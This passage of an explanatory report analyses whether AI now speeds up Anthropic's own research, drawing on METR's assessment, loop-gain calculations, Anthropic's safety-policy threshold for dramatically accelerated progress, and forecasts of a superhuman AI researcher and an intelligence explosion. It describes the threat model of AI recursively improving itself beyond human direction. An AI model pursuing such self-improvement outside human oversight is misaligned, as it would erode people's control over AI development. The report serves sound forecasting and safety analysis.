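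METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future for criticising the redactions. The 80 percent figure is therefore best treated as well-informed opinion, which is much better than an outsider's guess but is not a measurement that others can repeat.

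### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, infers from the doubled pace that Anthropic's research labour is now about ten times as productive. The argument has four steps:

- AI has made overall progress about twice as fast.
- Faster researchers do not make training runs larger, so algorithmic progress must have become 2 to 3 times as fast.
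- If labour and research compute matter equally, and research compute has not grown any faster than before, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- After several months at the faster pace, the remaining ideas are harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

The first step matters most because squaring magnifies any error in it. The table applies the argument to different starting figures, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. It assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress. The last column shows what happens if research compute has risen by the same factor as labour.

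| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed, no extra research compute | Labour needed, with extra research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.45 | 2.1 times | 1.45 times |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.7 (80 percent of a doubling) | 2.05 | 4.2 times | 2.05 times |
| 2 (METR's central figure) | 2.5 | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
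| 3 (METR's high figure) | 4 | 16 times | 4 times |

METR's own range of uncertainty is thus wide enough to allow anything from a doubling of labour to a sixteenfold rise.

The result of the second step depends on how much progress comes from algorithms. If they account for only half, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have contributed more than anything else at Anthropic suggests a figure in the lower part of Cotra's range.

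The third step fails if labour and research compute are strong complements, because adding labour alone could then never make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. Either labour can replace compute more easily than that, Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

The allowance for harder ideas in the fourth step depends heavily on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, and that research effort must also triple each year to sustain that rate. After two months at 2.5 times the normal pace, efficiency is 1.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been, so ideas are harder to find and research effort must rise 1.3-fold to compensate. If all of that has to come from labour, labour must rise by a further factor of 1.7, which brings the total increase to 11-fold.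 After six months, the same calculation gives more than 30-fold. Hardly anyone claims a gain that large, so if the faster pace has lasted six months, something besides labour, such as extra chips, has probably contributed.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure matches informal reports by Anthropic staff, who say the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. That is weak support, because people have usually overstated their own gains. Kwa's calculation from code output supported a gain of only 1.5 to 3 times, although it covered the second quarter of 2026 and counted only help with coding.

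### Fifteen percent per point

All of these figures concern the speed of progress and not the strength of the loop. To estimate its strength, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their elasticity condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The first factor compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. They estimate the third factor from the historical link between computing power and ECI scores, which implies that a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Gaining one point therefore takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency.

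Each new point requires algorithms to improve by about 15 percent, and with a return of 1, that takes about 15 percent more research effort. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15 percent, the increase is enough to reach the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to it had made research at least 15 percent more productive.

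Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This gives a loop gain of 0.56, below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

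Even 9 percent per point is probably too high, because the staff's estimate covers only labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort 2.1-fold, or about 5 percent per point.

The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published figures for that rate. The table keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year.

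| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest figure, a gain of 9 percent per point would already exceed the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

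The gain per point is also rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that the coding uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People may overestimate their gains, but that would explain the increase only if their bias had also grown. The bias may have grown somewhat, because people do more low-value work when AI makes it quick.

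At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, seven months correspond to about 8 points, so the uplift in coding rose by roughly 15 percent per point. This roughly matches the threshold, but coding is only part of research. Even if all research labour had sped up this much, applying Greenblatt's exponent would give only about 8 percent more research effort per point. The same method gives an average of 5 percent over the full 16 points, so the loop seems to have become markedly stronger while staying below the threshold.

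Cotra's tenfold gain would also leave open whether the loop can sustain itself. If labour has a weight of one half, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort. That would meet the 15 percent condition only if the whole gain had arrived within about eight points of capability.

### How progress can double below the threshold

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster, provided that staff and chips keep growing. Imagine a laboratory with these features:

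- Algorithmic efficiency triples each year because research effort does, and training compute grows 4.5-fold. Together these add about 17 ECI points a year.
- Discoveries come twice as fast if research effort doubles, and get harder as efficiency rises.
- AI then starts to add 9 percent to research effort for every point of capability.

The laboratory keeps hiring and buying chips as before. After a year, its algorithms are improving 2.8 times as fast and its models are gaining about 30 points a year, so overall progress is nearly 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, although the loop gain is only 0.56.

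Now suppose the laboratory stops adding staff and chips. Training runs no longer get larger, so progress drops at once to about 20 points a year. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and the improvement in AI is too small to make up for it. After another year, progress falls to about 9 points a year, roughly half the pace before AI began to help. If the loop gain had been above 1, algorithmic progress would have kept speeding up.

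METR's finding and the calibration are therefore compatible. METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving while its inputs were growing, whereas the 15 percent condition concerns what would happen if those inputs stopped growing. Nobody has tested this, and no leading company is likely to hold its inputs constant to do so.

### Growth spurts

Even a loop gain above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts that stall because AI has not improved some parts of training.

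In the earlier example, training involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI improves only one of them. As that process needs less computing power, its share of the total falls, and the loop gain falls with it. The table assumes an initial gain of 1.2.

| Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Its share of the total | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 1.2 |
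| 25 | 75 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 6.25 | 56.25 | 11% | 0.3 |

In this example, a single halving brings the loop below the threshold, even though AI does its part of the job as well as before. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect.

AI is likely to help a lot with making finished models run more efficiently, because checking the results takes few resources. Testing new architectures takes many more. Progress on data may also be slow, since a company can gain from filtering out poor text only once. AI might help more with creating new training tasks.

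Anthropic's acceleration could be a spurt of this kind. METR measured it on well-specified tasks, and AI was not yet contributing much by itself to the most important parts of training. But a lasting acceleration would look much the same in its early stage, because AI would presumably learn the easier parts first. The stall ends if AI starts to improve the slow process too. Records of which kinds of algorithm have gained most from AI would help distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration, but companies have not published them.

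### Revenue that buys chips

The 15 percent condition leaves out revenue. Better models earn more, and their developer can spend the income on chips and data, which make the next models better still. When Cunningham and colleagues include this revenue, the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add together, and only the sum has to exceed 1. If the research loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.44.

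Nobody knows whether gains in capability bring in enough money to sustain the loop, because there are no good estimates of how much an extra point of capability adds to a company's budget. Investors expecting later income have also provided much of the money so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026.

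The apparent acceleration in those figures could arise without any company's growth rate rising. Todd describes OpenAI as growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If those rates hold, Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total and the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold. Economic loops are also slower than research loops, since a company can install a better algorithm in days but may wait years for a new data centre.

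### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less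 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met that threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

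With a loop gain of 0.56, the imaginary laboratory above comes close to this threshold for speed but does not meet it, so Anthropic's announcement does not imply that its progress would keep accelerating without more staff and chips. Still, the company now expects AI to double its pace, which very few people would have predicted a year earlier. Even Greenblatt, who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

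### What forecasters expect next

Those who expect rapid compounding have moved their forecasts earlier since METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

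| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 today | February 2027 |

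The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because each relies on METR's estimate, Anthropic's reports about itself, or both. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4 percent. The group took the surprise as a reason to expect faster progress. It is also a reason to doubt the model, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong. When they added the condition that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May, the February date moved later.

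A superhuman AI researcher would not guarantee a self-sustaining loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that one would follow. It finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put the return to research, the ratio of those two growth rates, above 1. In that case, progress would speed up even on a fixed number of chips once AI did all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues' value of exactly 1 is the borderline, so fairly small errors in either growth rate are enough to change the conclusion. Forethought itself considers the fixed supply of computing power a major obstacle.

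More sceptical forecasters do not rule out an explosion. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the economist Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029, with AI systems more competent than any human expert, at about 20 percent. Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little less than an even chance.

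Toner and colleagues' report on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) workshop traces much of this disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works, which let each side fit the same evidence into its own view. This helps to explain why new evidence has not brought the two sides together. Someone who thinks of research as a fixed list of tasks sees METR's doubling as a sign that AI is getting through the list. Others, who expect the list to keep growing, can accept the same figure and predict faster progress with people still central to the research.

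In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which resembles the narrow acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

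This position is mostly about the world outside the laboratories, so a doubled pace of research at Anthropic does not refute it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption could also weaken the loop, because companies that earn less from their models can buy fewer chips. Local opposition can weaken it more directly by blocking data centres, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.
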